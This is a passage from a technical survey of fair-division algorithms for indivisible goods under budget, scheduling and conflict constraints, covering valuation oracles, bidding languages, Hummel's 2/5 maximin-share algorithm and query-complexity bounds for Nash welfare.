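The table is manageable when the budget is a small number. For 60 goods and a budget of $100,000 in whole dollars, it has six million entries, which a computer fills in well under a second. But the input contains only the digits of the budget, and each extra digit makes the table ten times larger. If the goods are files and the budget is a one-terabyte disk measured in bytes, the table has 60 trillion entries. If all the numbers have 60 binary digits, the input still fits in one kilobyte, but the table can have 60 times 10¹⁸ entries, more than the number of subsets of the goods. The running time is polynomial in the budget but exponential in the number of its digits. Polynomial time is defined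 by the length of the input, so the method does not run in polynomial time. Rounding the numbers shrinks the table, but the answers are then no longer exact.

The strength of this objection depends on the preferences. Someone dividing goods among people with dollar budgets can compute exact values and may reasonably ignore the worst case. The same approach does not work in general for the timetable and conflict problems, because they stay hard even when the numbers have few digits.

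### Short descriptions and easy descriptions

The difficulty also depends on how the preferences are written down. One could write a hereditary valuation as a list of the feasible sets that have no room for another good. The running example has four such sets. To value a bundle, a program adds up the values of the goods that the bundle shares with each listed set and keeps the largest total. This takes time proportional to the length of the list, but with 50 goods of size 1 and a budget of 25, the list contains all 126 trillion bundles of 25 goods.

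Auction theorists faced the same choice, because a bidder who wants combinations of goods has to describe her valuation to the auctioneer. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* compares several languages for such bids, all built from atomic bids, each of which is a bundle with a price. In an XOR bid, at most one atomic bid counts, while in an OR bid, any number can count as long as no two use the same good. Suppose an heir offers 5 for the clock and desk, 6 for the desk and lamp, and 4 for the lamp and rug. All four goods together are worth 6 to her if this is an XOR bid and 5 + 4 = 9 if it is an OR bid.

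Nisan calls a language polynomially interpretable if a program can compute the value of any bundle from the bid in polynomial time. XOR bids have this property because one pass through the list finds the highest price that applies. Unless P = NP, OR bids lack it, since the program has to find the non-overlapping atomic bids with the highest total price. *Bidding Languages* (Endriss, 2009) derives this hardness from set packing, the problem of choosing disjoint sets from a list. Choosing the atomic bids is also an instance of the earlier conflict problem, with an edge between any two that share a good.

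XOR bids are easy to evaluate but can be long. If every good has a positive value, an additive valuation over m goods takes m atomic bids in the OR language but 2^m − 1 in the XOR language. XOR needs one for each non-empty bundle because every bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle inside it. OR bids, however, cannot express substitutes, even when a bidder simply wants one of two goods.

Mixtures of OR and XOR bids can do better than either alone, but the order of mixing matters. In Nisan's example, half the goods are red, half are blue, and a bidder wants goods of only one colour. With 60 goods, she needs only 60 atomic bids if she can join the reds by OR, join the blues by OR, and then join the two groups by XOR. If she can only join XOR bids together by OR, she needs more than two billion. Yet her value for any bundle is trivial to compute, because it is the larger of the number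 of reds and the number of blues. A long description therefore doesn't show that the values are hard to compute.

Nisan suggests two reasons why auction researchers have not restricted themselves to polynomially interpretable languages: such languages express too little, and the auctioneer has to solve an optimisation problem of the same kind anyway to pick the winners. The second reason seems weaker in fair division. To check EF1, an algorithm needs each agent's value for the other agents' bundles, and choosing an allocation doesn't produce those values.

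Agents can also express their preferences as logical formulas, an approach Boutilier and Hoos developed for auctions in *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*. An agent might attach the number 5 to the condition "the piano and the stool, or the desk", and value a bundle at the sum of the numbers whose conditions it meets. A program can check each condition directly, so values are easy to compute, but allocation can still be very hard. Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang studied agents who each have a single formula and care only whether their bundle satisfies it. They proved that deciding whether an efficient and envy-free allocation exists is complete for a complexity class thought to lie beyond NP.

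The most general of the formats that are easy to evaluate is a circuit, a network of logic gates that takes one bit per good and outputs the digits of the bundle's value. Computing the value takes one pass through the gates. Goldberg and colleagues allow a few lines of code as a description, and they also require a form that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

That requirement matters because a bundle's value can be hard to compute even when the program describing it is short and fast. Nisan also considers "applet bids", which are fast programs that take a bundle and a hint. The bundle's value is the highest output that any hint produces. For a budget, the hint could be a subset of the bundle, and the program would check that the subset fits the budget and add up the values of its items. Each run is quick, but finding the best hint is the knapsack problem. Nisan sees no hope for a reasonable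 allocation algorithm that accepts every such program.

In general, one probably cannot do the hard work once in advance by converting a conflict graph into a short circuit. A conflict graph with goods for every possible three-condition clause over k variables has on the order of k³ goods, and every formula built from these clauses corresponds to one of its bundles. A short circuit for this single valuation would decide, for each of those formulas, whether it has a solution, and most complexity theorists think that no such circuits exist for large k.

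| Written input | Computing one value exactly | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, values and a budget | NP-hard, but fast if the budget is a small number | 2m + 1 numbers |
| Jobs with lengths and windows | NP-hard | 4 numbers per job |
| Conflict graph and values | NP-hard | m numbers and at most m(m − 1)/2 edges |
| List of feasible sets | Easy | Can be exponential in m |
| XOR bid | Easy | Exponential even for additive values |
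| OR bid | NP-hard | m atomic bids for additive values, but no substitutes |
| Formulas with numbers attached | Easy | Short for some valuations |
| Circuit that outputs the value | Easy | Short for some valuations |

No format in the table is short for every valuation, as Li and Vetta's counting argument already implied.

### When exact values are easy to compute

Some preferences are both short to describe and easy to evaluate, so a valuation oracle for them hides no hard computation. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don’t Add up*, consider agents that are groups of people, as when a city allocates public housing among ethnic groups. Each member has a value for each flat, and a group values a set of flats at the highest total its members can get with at most one flat each. Computing that total is a maximum-weight matching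 problem, and it is easy despite the number of possible assignments. With 60 people and 60 flats there are about 10⁸² assignments, far more than the 10¹⁸ subsets in the budget case, but the standard matching algorithm finds the best one in on the order of 60³, or 216,000, steps.

Matroids are another example. A matroid is a hereditary set system with an exchange property, meaning that if one feasible set has more goods than another, some good from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without making it infeasible. Sets of goods that respect a cap on each category form a matroid, as do sets of network edges that contain no cycle. A program can value a bundle by going through the goods from most to least valuable and keeping each one that forms a feasible set with those already kept. For 60 goods, this takes one sort and 60 feasibility tests. Hummel notes that an exact valuation oracle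 for a matroid therefore needs only a procedure for testing feasibility. That procedure must also be fast, as it is for category caps and cycle-free sets of edges.

The budget example is not a matroid, because {b, c} has more goods than {a} but neither b nor c can be added to {a} within the budget. So the same method fails on it, returning 13 instead of 14.

Some cases of the timetable problem are also easy. If every job has a fixed start and end, the program sorts the jobs by end time and decides for each whether to skip it or take it along with the best set of jobs that end before it starts. Unlike the knapsack table, this needs only one entry per job, no matter how long the numbers are. If every job takes one unit of time, the problem is a matching between jobs and time slots. There may be billions of slots, but Li and colleagues show that the program can ignore most of them. With 60 jobs,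 one can shift any schedule later until each job is in one of the last 60 slots before some deadline, so 3,600 slots are enough.

The conference sessions have fixed times, so the value of a bundle of sessions is also easy to compute. The conflicts of interest among administrators could form any graph, and no fast exact method is known for computing values on arbitrary graphs. Even when values are easy to compute, a fair division may still be hard to find. Chiarelli, Krnc and colleagues (2020), in *Fair allocation of indivisible goods under conflict constraints*, prove that maximising the value of the worst-off agent is NP-hard on bipartite graphs, where the value of a single bundle is easy to compute.

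One can also avoid values that are hard to compute by changing the problem. In Hummel and Hetland's model, all goods must be allocated, and no agent may receive two that conflict. Every bundle is then worth the sum of its goods' values. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time on any conflict graph, provided that the largest number of conflicts per good, Δ, is more than 2 and less than the number of agents. It guarantees each agent at least 1/Δ of her maximin share, although an allocation that gives every agent at least 1/3 of her share always exists.

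Under this rule, an EF1 allocation may not exist. Suppose two agents both value two goods at 1 and everything else at 0, and a third good conflicts with both of those goods. Whoever gets the third good can take neither of the other two, so the other agent must take both, and removing one of them does not end the envy. If agents may receive goods that they cannot use together, envy-cycle elimination always finds an EF1 allocation, but it has to compare bundles whose values may be hard to compute. Letting some goods go unallocated does not fully restore EF1. Equbal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Allocation under Conflict Constraints*, look for EF1 allocations that are maximal, meaning that no unallocated good can be given to any agent without creating a conflict. For three agents with the same monotone valuation, such an allocation may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

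### An oracle result as a module that needs a solver

The natural reply on behalf of valuation oracles is that an oracle result is a module. It handles the fairness part of the problem, and the user supplies a solver for the values. If the algorithm makes Q queries, the solver takes at most T steps for each, and everything else takes R steps, the total is at most

$$Q \cdot T + R.$$

When Q, T and R are all polynomial, so is the total. The reply is therefore fully correct for matchings, matroids with a fast feasibility test and jobs with fixed times. For budgets with long numbers, flexible jobs and general conflict graphs, T is exponential in the worst case for every known exact solver, so the program can take exponential time even if Q is 1.

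Hummel defines an exact valuation oracle as one that answers in polynomial time, and observes that no such oracle exists for budgets unless P = NP. A guarantee that assumes such an oracle is still true for budgets, but if P ≠ NP, nobody can meet its condition on every input. A different algorithm might still find the allocation in polynomial time without computing the hard values.

The module is still useful in practice. A clerk with 60 jobs could plug in a commercial optimisation package, which may well finish quickly even though its worst case is exponential. Someone with dollar budgets could use the knapsack table, and a conference organiser could use the method for fixed times. A faster solver speeds up the whole program. But of these three, only the conference organiser has a polynomial bound on running time for every input.

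Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm guarantees 1/3 of the maximin share if it has exact values, but they say that this version is not efficient in general. They claim polynomial time, "without any oracle assumptions", only for a version that computes the values approximately and guarantees a smaller fraction of that share.

Such a replacement needs its own proof, because small errors in a fast solver can invalidate the reasoning inside the module. Suppose a program values bundles in the running example by picking goods in order of value per unit of size. It computes a value of only 13 for {a, b, c, d} but 14 for {b, c, d}, because without a it picks b and c. Adding a therefore lowers the computed value, but the proof that envy-cycle elimination gives EF1 assumes that adding a good never lowers a bundle's value.

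## Replacing the exact oracle with an approximation that can be computed

The value-per-size method caused problems because the algorithm treated the solver's output as the bundle's value. Hummel instead has the solver return a set of goods. Given a bundle, an approximate valuation oracle returns a feasible subset worth at least a fraction 1 − ε of the bundle's value. The algorithm computes the subset's value exactly by adding up the values of its goods, although a better feasible subset may exist. For budgets, any knapsack FPTAS can serve as this oracle. An exact valuation oracle also works, with ε = 0, because the discarding procedure described earlier turns its outputs into feasible sets.

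### The lone divider

The algorithm builds on a method that Steinhaus and Kuhn used for cutting cakes. One agent, the lone divider, makes one bundle for each agent left, all of them good enough for her. The others say which bundles they would accept. Some agents then each leave with a bundle, the other goods go back into the pool, and one of the remaining agents divides next.

Choosing who leaves is difficult. Suppose a divider makes three bundles, and the other two agents both accept only the first. If one of them takes it, the other loses goods she values highly and may not be able to reach her target later. The divider should instead take the second or third bundle, since neither of the other agents accepts those.

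Elad Aigner-Horev and Erel Segal-Halevi gave the general rule, which they call an envy-free matching. It pairs some agents with bundles they accept, so that no unpaired agent would accept any bundle that leaves. Such a matching always exists here. If the agents cannot all be paired, some group of them accepts fewer bundles than it has members. Setting aside the group with the largest shortfall, along with every bundle that any of its members accepts, leaves agents who can all be paired with the remaining bundles, because otherwise adding some of them to the group would increase the shortfall. The divider accepts every bundle, so she is never in the group, and at least one agent therefore leaves in each round. Finding the largest envy-free matching takes polynomial time.

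### Half of every maximin share

Hummel used this method to prove that a 1/2-MMS allocation always exists when all agents have the same feasible sets. Each agent's target is half her maximin share, and every bundle a divider makes must be feasible.

The proof has to show that an agent can still divide the remaining goods when her turn comes. Suppose other agents have already taken k bundles, and scale her values so that her maximin share is 1. She accepted none of those bundles, so each is worth less than 1/2 to her. Each bundle is feasible, so its value is the sum of the values of its goods, and the goods in all k bundles are together worth less than k/2 to her.

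Each of the n parts of her maximin partition was worth at least 1 at the start. A part drops below 1/2 only if it loses more than 1/2, so fewer than k parts have dropped that far. That leaves at least n − k + 1 parts worth at least 1/2, and she needs only n − k, one for each remaining agent.

Hummel uses the spare part to raise the target. With a target of α, the argument works as long as kα ≤ (k + 1)(1 − α). The hardest case is k = n − 1, which gives a guarantee of

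$$\alpha = \frac{n}{2n-1}.$$

For ten agents this is 10/19, or about 0.526, and for two agents it is 2/3.

Two agents cannot always both get more than 2/3 of their maximin shares. In Hummel's example, the goods are numbered 1 to 8, and the feasible sets are {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6, 7}, {3, 4, 6}, {2, 7, 8} and their subsets. The first agent values goods 4 and 8 at 0 and the rest at 1, so she can get a value of 3 only from {1, 2, 3} or {5, 6, 7}. The second values goods 1 and 5 at 0 and the rest at 1, so she needs {3, 4, 6} or {2, 7, 8}. Both have a maximin share of 3. But each of the first agent's triples shares a good with each of the second's, so at least one agent gets at most 2, which is 2/3 of her maximin share.

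The proof fails without the requirement that bundles be feasible, even though a bundle is worth no more than its best feasible part. Suppose nine goods form a three-by-three grid, and an agent can use goods from only one row. Two agents value the three goods in the top row at 1 each and the rest at 0. The third agent values all nine goods at 1 each, so her maximin share is 3.

The first agent divides the goods into three columns, each worth 1 to her. A column is also worth only 1 to the third agent, below her target of 1.5, so the first two agents leave with a column each. The third agent gets the last column, which is worth a third of her maximin share. Each column taken by the others removed three goods, although she valued it at only 1. If the first agent had trimmed each column to the goods she could use, the first two agents would have left with one good each from the top row. Two full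 rows would have remained, each worth 3 to the third agent.

### Two fifths in polynomial time

The existence proof does not give a fast algorithm, because each divider starts from her maximin partition, which is NP-hard to find. If she starts from an approximate partition instead, half of each part is worth only half of the approximate share. Polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee partitions better than 2/3 of the maximin share unless P = NP, so this approach can guarantee at most 1/3 of the maximin share.

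Hummel's algorithm therefore builds the divider's bundles directly from the remaining goods, with a target of 2/5. Suppose for now that the oracle is exact and the divider's maximin share is known to be 1. A good is large if it is worth more than 1/5 to her and small otherwise.

In the first phase, any single good worth at least 2/5 becomes a bundle. The algorithm then queries the oracle on all the small goods and at most one large good. If the oracle returns a set worth at least 2/5, the algorithm drops goods from it one at a time, as long as the rest is still worth at least 2/5, and sets the result aside as a bundle. It repeats this until no such query returns a set worth at least 2/5.

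In the second phase, the algorithm uses only pairs of large goods. It builds a graph with a node for each large good and an edge between any two that are worth at least 2/5 together, then finds the largest set of edges that share no node. This is the maximum matching problem, which can be solved in polynomial time on any graph. The two goods joined by each edge in the matching become a bundle.

The first phase is meant to avoid wasting value. A bundle from that phase with two or more goods contains a small good. Removing that good would lower the bundle's value by at most 1/5 and leave less than 2/5, so the bundle is worth less than 3/5. The bundles that earlier agents took are worth less than 2/5 to the divider.

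Suppose r bundles are gone by the end of the first phase, counting those that earlier agents took and those already set aside. A part of the divider's maximin partition drops below 2/5 only if it loses more than 3/5. No bundle of several goods removes that much, and a single good affects only one part, so at most r parts have dropped below 2/5. At least n − r parts are therefore still worth at least 2/5. Each of these must contain two large goods, since otherwise the first phase would not have ended. Two large goods are worth more than 2/5 together, and they form a feasible bundle because they come from the same feasible part. The graph therefore has at least n − r edges, no two of which share a node, so the second phase finds enough bundles.

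The scheme also works with larger groups of goods. If the second phase used triples and the limit for a large good were 1/7, the guarantee would be 3/7. But finding the largest number of disjoint triples is NP-hard in general, while the same problem for pairs is easy. Hummel notes that existing set-packing algorithms can make the running time exponential only in the number of agents. Special constraints can also allow a guarantee above 2/5. For goods in categories with lower and upper quotas, *Maximin Shares with Lower Quotas* (Kinoshita and Igarashi, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees n/(2n − 1).

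### How much error the algorithm can absorb

In practice the maximin share is unknown and the oracle is imprecise. Hummel handles the unknown share much as Li and Vetta did in their 11/30 algorithm. The algorithm starts with too high an estimate of each agent's share. Whenever an agent acting as the divider cannot make enough bundles, it lowers her estimate and restarts.

The proof allows an oracle error of up to 1/(n + 1) and an estimate of up to 5n/(5n − 1) times the true share. For ten agents, these limits are 1/11 and 50/49. Suppose the divider's true share is 49 and her estimate is 50, so her target is 20.

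- An imprecise oracle might overlook a part that is worth only slightly more than 20. It cannot overlook one worth 22, because 10/11 of 22 is 20.
- A part worth 49 stays above that level unless it loses more than 27.
- Each bundle that has gone took less than 3/5 of 50, which is 30. (A single good may be worth more, but it still spoils only one part.)

If s bundles of several goods have been removed, they took less than 30s in total. Spoiling s + 1 parts would take more than 27(s + 1), which is at least 30s for s up to 9. So s bundles can spoil at most s parts, just as with an exact oracle. At s = 9, 27(s + 1) and 30s are both 270, so the two errors together use up all the slack. The spare part that allowed a higher target in the existence proof here covers the errors instead.

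The second phase needs one more check, since the oracle might return only one good of a pair. By then every large good is worth between 10 and 20, so each good in a pair accounts for more than a third of the pair's value. Dropping either would cause an error of more than 1/3, above the limit for any number of agents, so the oracle has to return both.

Every agent therefore gets at least 2/5 of her estimate, and the estimate never falls below her true share if the algorithm lowers it in small enough steps. Multiplying it by (5n − 1)/(5n) after each failure is a small enough step. This leads to at most about 5n ln m failures per agent, or about 2,050 runs in total for ten agents and 60 goods.

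(Hummel's pseudocode needs two small repairs to match this proof. It multiplies the estimate by n/(n + 1), which can take it below the true share. It also always includes a large good in the first-phase queries, so it makes no bundles at all when every good is small. Neither repair affects the theorem.)

### Budgets

For agents with budgets, this gives a guarantee in time polynomial in the size of the written input, using a knapsack FPTAS with ε = 1/(n + 1) as the oracle. The required precision grows with the number of agents n, so the oracle's running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, as an FPTAS's is. A scheme that took m^(1/ε) steps would take m^(n + 1) steps here, which is exponential in n. For ten agents and 60 goods, the quadratic-time scheme mentioned earlier takes on the order of 60 + 11², or about 180, steps per query, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

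The agents may also have different budgets. The agent with the smallest remaining budget divides first, so that her bundles fit within everyone else's budget. The proof needs only this nesting of the feasible sets, and Hummel shows that the algorithm can find the order if it isn't given. Without nesting, even the existence guarantee n/(2n − 1) fails. Suppose there are four goods, each worth 1. One agent can use the first and second together or the third and fourth, and the other can use the second and third or the fourth and first. Both have a maximin share of 2, but if one gets a pair she can use, the remaining pair is worth only 1 to the other.

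*The budgeted maximin share allocation problem* (Deng and Li, 2024) gives a different algorithm for budgets. Among the remaining agents who can still reach their target, it picks the one with the smallest budget and uses a knapsack algorithm to find a high-value set of goods within that budget. It then moves goods from this set into a bag one at a time until the bag reaches some agent's target. Before the last good is added, the bag is worth less than the target α to every waiting agent, and that good is also worth less than α, so a waiting agent can lose almost 2α. In Hummel's algorithm she loses less than 1.5α. This accounts for most of the difference between the guarantees, since 1 − 2α = α gives 1/3 and 1 − 1.5α = α gives 2/5.

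Hummel compares the new result with a guarantee of 1/3 − ε from an earlier version of Deng and Li's paper, but the journal version reaches the full 1/3 in polynomial time. With a knapsack algorithm that attains a fraction β of the optimum, the journal version guarantees β/(1 + 2β − 2β/n), which is at least 1/3 when β ≥ n/(n + 2). So this algorithm can also tolerate a small error in the knapsack solution, though Hummel's guarantee of 2/5 is still better.

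### The running example with a bad oracle

With two agents, the oracle's error is allowed to be as large as 1/3, but the value-per-size method can exceed even that limit. Given {a, b, c}, it returns only a, worth 9, when the best feasible set is worth 14, an error of 36%.

The least helpful oracle that still meets the limit always returns the least valuable feasible set worth at least two thirds of the bundle's value.

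| Bundle | True value | Oracle's answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, d} | 13 | {a} | 9 |
| {b, d} | 11 | {b, d} | 11 |
| {c, d} | 11 | {c, d} | 11 |
| {b, c} | 14 | {b, c} | 14 |
| {a, b} | 9 | {b} | 7 |

As before, two agents split the four goods. Each has a budget of 10 and a maximin share of 13, and both estimates start at 28. The first agent divides and must find two bundles. After each failure, the algorithm multiplies her estimate by 9/10.

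| Her estimate | Her target | Bundles she finds |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 11.2 | {b, c} |
| 25.2 | 10.08 | {b, d} |
| 22.68 | 9.07 | {b, d} |
| 20.41 | 8.16 | {a} and {b, d} |

The second agent's estimate is still 28, so her target is 11.2 and she accepts neither {a} nor {b, d}. The first agent therefore takes one of them. If the first agent takes {a}, the second takes {b, c}, which she values at 14. The leftover good d can go to the first agent, whose bundle is then worth 13 to her, and both agents have their full maximin share.

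If the first agent takes {b, d} instead, the second cannot reach 11.2 with a and c. Her estimate drops to 25.2 and the algorithm restarts. This time she accepts {b, d}, worth 11, and the first agent gets {a}, worth 9, with c still unallocated. A value of 9 is 69% of the maximin share, above the guaranteed 40%.

An exact oracle would have found {a, d} and {b, c} in the first run. The bad oracle requires three or four extra runs and may lead to a worse allocation, but each agent is still guaranteed at least 5.2, which is 2/5 of 13.

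### Less accurate oracles

Some valuations have no FPTAS, and the best available solver attains only a fixed fraction β of the true value. Hummel's algorithm still works with a lower target α. A good is large if it is worth more than α/2, and each bundle of several goods then costs the divider less than 3α/2. The oracle cannot overlook a part that still has α/β left, so spoiling a part takes a loss of more than 1 − α/β. The argument goes through if this is at least 3α/2, which gives

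$$\alpha = \frac{\beta}{1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\beta}.$$

With β = 1, this is again 2/5. The formula does not depend on n, so it does not use the spare part, and the more careful analysis above gives a better result when β is close to 1.

Two conditions must hold. First, 1/β must be at most polynomial in the input size, because the number of runs grows with 1/β. Second, either β is at least 2/3 or the algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a pair of goods is feasible. An oracle with β below 2/3 might return only one good of a feasible pair, and the second phase would then miss the pair. The second condition is easy to meet in practice. For two jobs, the algorithm can try both orders, and for two goods that may conflict, it can look up whether they share an edge.

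### Interval scheduling and a correction

The clerk's problem of dividing part-time jobs is a case with a fixed β. Li, Li and Zhang solved it by filling a bag with jobs in *Fair Scheduling for Time-dependent Resources*, the 2021 conference version of the paper that introduced the clerk. First, anyone who values a single job at her target or more takes it and leaves. The algorithm then adds jobs to a bag until the solver finds a good enough timetable in it for some agent. That agent keeps the jobs in the timetable and returns the others, for the same reason that Hummel's dividers trim their bundles.

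Here the solver's error counts twice. An agent who is still waiting did not take the bag before its last job was added, but the solver may have undervalued the bag for her. The jobs that leave with another agent may therefore be worth up to α/β to her, plus up to α for the last one. She then needs a part with at least α/β left, because the solver may undervalue that too. This requires 1 − α/β − α ≥ α/β, so α can be at most β/(2 + β). In Hummel's algorithm, the other agents judge bundles that are already feasible, so their values are exact sums and the solver's error counts only once.

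| Fraction β that the solver attains | Li and colleagues, β/(2 + β) | Hummel, β/(1 + 3β/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.310 | 0.383 |
| 0.6448 | 0.244 | 0.328 |
| 1/2 | 0.200 | 0.286 |

Li and colleagues stated a guarantee of 0.24 − ε, using β = 0.6448 from a scheduling algorithm by Im, Li and Moseley. Hummel points out that this appears to be an oversight, because the 0.6448 result is for unweighted jobs, where the aim is to complete as many as possible. The clerk's students like some jobs more than others, so the solver has to maximise the total value of the jobs. For this weighted problem, Hummel uses β = 1/2, from work by Bar-Noy and colleagues.

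Li and colleagues' figure of 0.24 is mistaken in general, though it holds if every job is worth the same. Their method and the formula β/(2 + β) are still correct. With β = 1/2, the formula gives 1/5, which is more than the 1/8 known for XOS valuations with a richer oracle, the result they set out to improve.

The conference version and the full version both contain the 0.24 figure without a correction. Both date from 2021, before Hummel's paper, so neither could have included a response to it.

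With β = 1/2, Hummel's formula gives 2/7, or about 0.286, so a different algorithm can achieve a guarantee of 0.24 for weighted jobs. The 2/7 guarantee requires a solver that attains β = 1/2 in time polynomial in the length of the input, even when release times and deadlines are long numbers. An algorithm that tries every possible starting time does not qualify, for the same reason as the knapsack table. With β = 0.49, the guarantee falls only to 0.282.

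If the jobs have fixed times or all take one unit of time, exact values are easy to compute and the guarantee rises to 2/5.

Li and colleagues also tested bag-filling on random instances with 5 to 15 agents and 100 to 1,000 jobs. They compared it with round-robin, in which agents take turns picking the job that adds most to their timetable. With many jobs per agent, plain bag-filling did clearly worse, because agents left as soon as they had their guaranteed fraction, which left many jobs unassigned. When agents then took turns picking from the leftover jobs, every agent did better on average than under round-robin alone. All the jobs had fixed times, so the tests did not involve an approximate solver.

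### Conflicting goods

The existence result carries over to goods that conflict in pairs. When Δ, the largest number of conflicts of any good, is less than the number of agents, Hummel's proof raises Hummel and Hetland's existence guarantee from 1/3 to 1/2. The resulting allocation may leave out some goods, but each of them conflicts with at most Δ others, so at least one agent holds nothing that conflicts with it and can take it.

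The oracle has to find a conflict-free set of high value, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any fixed fraction of the best set's value on every graph. An algorithm can always return the single most valuable good, which gives β = 1/m. With 60 goods, Hummel's formula then guarantees only 1/61.5 of the maximin share, which is of little use. The guarantee is 2/5 on graphs where the best conflict-free set is easy to find, such as conflict graphs of conference sessions with fixed times.

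Graphs in which each good has few conflicts fall between these extremes. A simple solver repeatedly takes the most valuable remaining good and discards everything that conflicts with it. Each good it takes rules out at most Δ goods of the best set, none worth more than the good taken, so β is at least 1/Δ. The formula then gives a guarantee of 1/(Δ + 3/2), slightly less than the 1/Δ guaranteed by Hummel and Hetland's polynomial-time algorithm. Hummel says that the new results do not improve on 1/Δ in general.

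A better solver gives a guarantee above 1/Δ when Δ is at least 4. For Δ = 10, the solver starts by dividing the goods into four groups at random. Whenever a good has more than two conflicts inside its own group, the solver moves it to another group that contains at most two of its conflicts, and such a group always exists. Each move reduces the number of conflicts within groups, so the moves end. The remaining conflicts within each group form simple paths and cycles, which makes the group's best conflict-free set easy to find. The best of the four sets is worth at least a quarter of the overall optimum, so β = 1/4 and the guarantee is 2/11, or about 0.18, compared with 1/Δ = 0.1. For Δ = 4, two groups are enough, and the guarantee is 2/7 instead of 1/4.

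## Whether stronger queries save work or move it into the oracle

The algorithms so far need only value queries, or a solver that stands in for them. Demand and XOS queries can lead to much better guarantees, but somebody still has to compute the answers. The clearest evidence on both points concerns two ways of scoring an allocation. One is the value that the worst-off agent receives. The other is Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' values:

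$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i(A_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Suppose two agents with the budget of 10 share the four goods of the running example. The split into {a, d} and {b, c} gives the worst-off agent 13 and has a Nash welfare of √(13 · 14), or about 13.5. The split into {a, b} and {c, d} gives the worst-off agent 9 and has a Nash welfare of about 9.95. When all agents have the same valuation, as here, the most the worst-off agent can get is their common maximin share.

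An algorithm is within a factor c of the optimum if its allocation always scores at least 1/c of the best possible score.

### How a valuable bundle escapes value queries

*Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for XOS agents, approximating either objective to within a factor of O(n^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0, takes exponentially many value queries. The proof adapts a construction that Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira had used for the sum of the agents' values.

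One example has 1,000 agents and a million goods, and starts with a valuation that depends only on how many goods a bundle has. The first 100 goods count 1 each, and further goods add nothing until the bundle has more than 33,333 goods. The whole bundle is then worth 0.003 times its number of goods. This valuation is XOS because it is the maximum of a list of additive functions. The list has one function for each set of 100 goods, which puts 1 on each good in the set, and one that puts 0.003 on every good. If all agents have this valuation, the worst-off agent gets a value of at most 100, because the smallest bundle in any allocation has at most 1,000 goods.

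We now split the goods at random into 1,000 secret bundles of 1,000 goods, one for each agent, and add to each agent's list a function that assigns value 1 to every good in her secret bundle. If all agents receive their secret bundles, each gets a value of 1,000.

A value query reveals something about the secret bundle only if the new function gives the queried goods a higher value than all the old functions do. A query about 33,333 goods includes about 33 of the agent's secret goods on average, and it would have to include more than 100 to change the answer. Smaller queries include fewer on average, and for larger ones the 0.003 function raises the threshold to three times the average. By a standard bound on random samples, any given query has less than a one in 10¹⁸ chance of revealing anything about the bundle. An algorithm could therefore make a trillion queries and almost certainly receive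 the same answers as if the secret bundles did not exist. Its worst-off agent would then almost certainly get at most 100, a tenth of what is possible. The loss in Nash welfare is almost as large, because a geometric mean never exceeds the average, which here is at most 103.

In the general proof, the gap grows almost as fast as n, while the chance that a query succeeds shrinks exponentially in a power of n. The proof allows unlimited computation between queries.

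The 0.003 function hides the secret bundle. Without it, a query about all million goods would return 1,000 instead of 100, and the procedure from Hummel's paper would then discard goods until only the secret bundle remained. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare Under Binary XOS and Binary Subadditive Valuations* (Barman and Verma, 2021) studies valuations in which every good adds either 0 or 1 to any bundle, which rules out such a function. Value queries are enough to get within a factor of 288 of the best Nash welfare when these valuations are XOS, but when they are subadditive, any factor that grows substantially more slowly than n still requires exponentially many value queries.

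The algorithm of Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues uses only value queries and gets within a factor of 8n of the optimum on both objectives for subadditive agents. It matches each agent with one valuable good, lines up the other goods and moves a knife along the line. Whenever a waiting agent values the goods behind the knife at 1/(2n) or more of her value for the goods she faced at the start, she takes them.

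### What demand queries buy

A single demand query with every good priced at 0.5 finds the secret bundle. That bundle is worth 1,000 and costs 500, so its surplus is 500. A bundle of 100 other goods has a surplus of only 50, and under the 0.003 function any bundle costs more than it is worth. One such query to each of the 1,000 agents therefore gives the best allocation. An XOS query about all the goods would not help, because it would return the 0.003 function, which gives the full set its value of 3,000.

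Turning this advantage into a general guarantee took longer. The 2021 algorithm by Barman and colleagues used demand and XOS queries to get within O(n^(53/54)) of the best Nash welfare for XOS agents. This was the first factor to grow more slowly than n, but for 1,000 agents n^(53/54) is still about 880. Dobzinski, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations*, then reached a constant factor for all subadditive agents with demand queries alone. For the worst-off agent, the best factor with demand queries was 2n − 1 until Chen, Feng and colleagues (November 2026) reached O(√n) in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*. They credit OpenAI's models with the main algorithmic ideas.

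The 2023 proof gives a constant factor of 375,000 for Nash welfare. Since value queries already give a factor of 8n for n agents, the stronger queries improve the proven factor only when there are more than 46,875 agents. Dobzinski and colleagues hope that later work will lower the constant, as happened for submodular valuations, where it fell from 380 to about 4.

### A linear program over bundles

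Both of these demand-query algorithms begin by letting agents hold fractions of bundles. Write $x_{i,S}$ for the fraction of bundle S that agent i holds. Each agent's fractions add up to 1, and nobody can hand out more than one unit of any good:

$$\sum_{S} x_{i,S} = 1 \ \text{ for each agent } i, \qquad \sum_i \sum_{S \ni g} x_{i,S} \le 1 \ \text{ for each good } g.$$

In the running example, each of the two agents could hold half of {a, d} and half of {b, c}, for an average value of 13.5. For the worst-off agent, the program uses only bundles that are worth at least some target to their holder, and the algorithm searches for a high target at which the program still has a solution. For Nash welfare, the program maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the agents' average values.

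The obstacle is size, because every agent has 2^m fractions, one for each bundle. Linear programs come in pairs, though, and the partner of this one (its dual) has few unknowns and many constraints. Suppose one agent has a share $x_g$ of each good and wants the best mix of bundles that she can make from those shares. The dual looks for a price $p_g$ for each good and one more number q:

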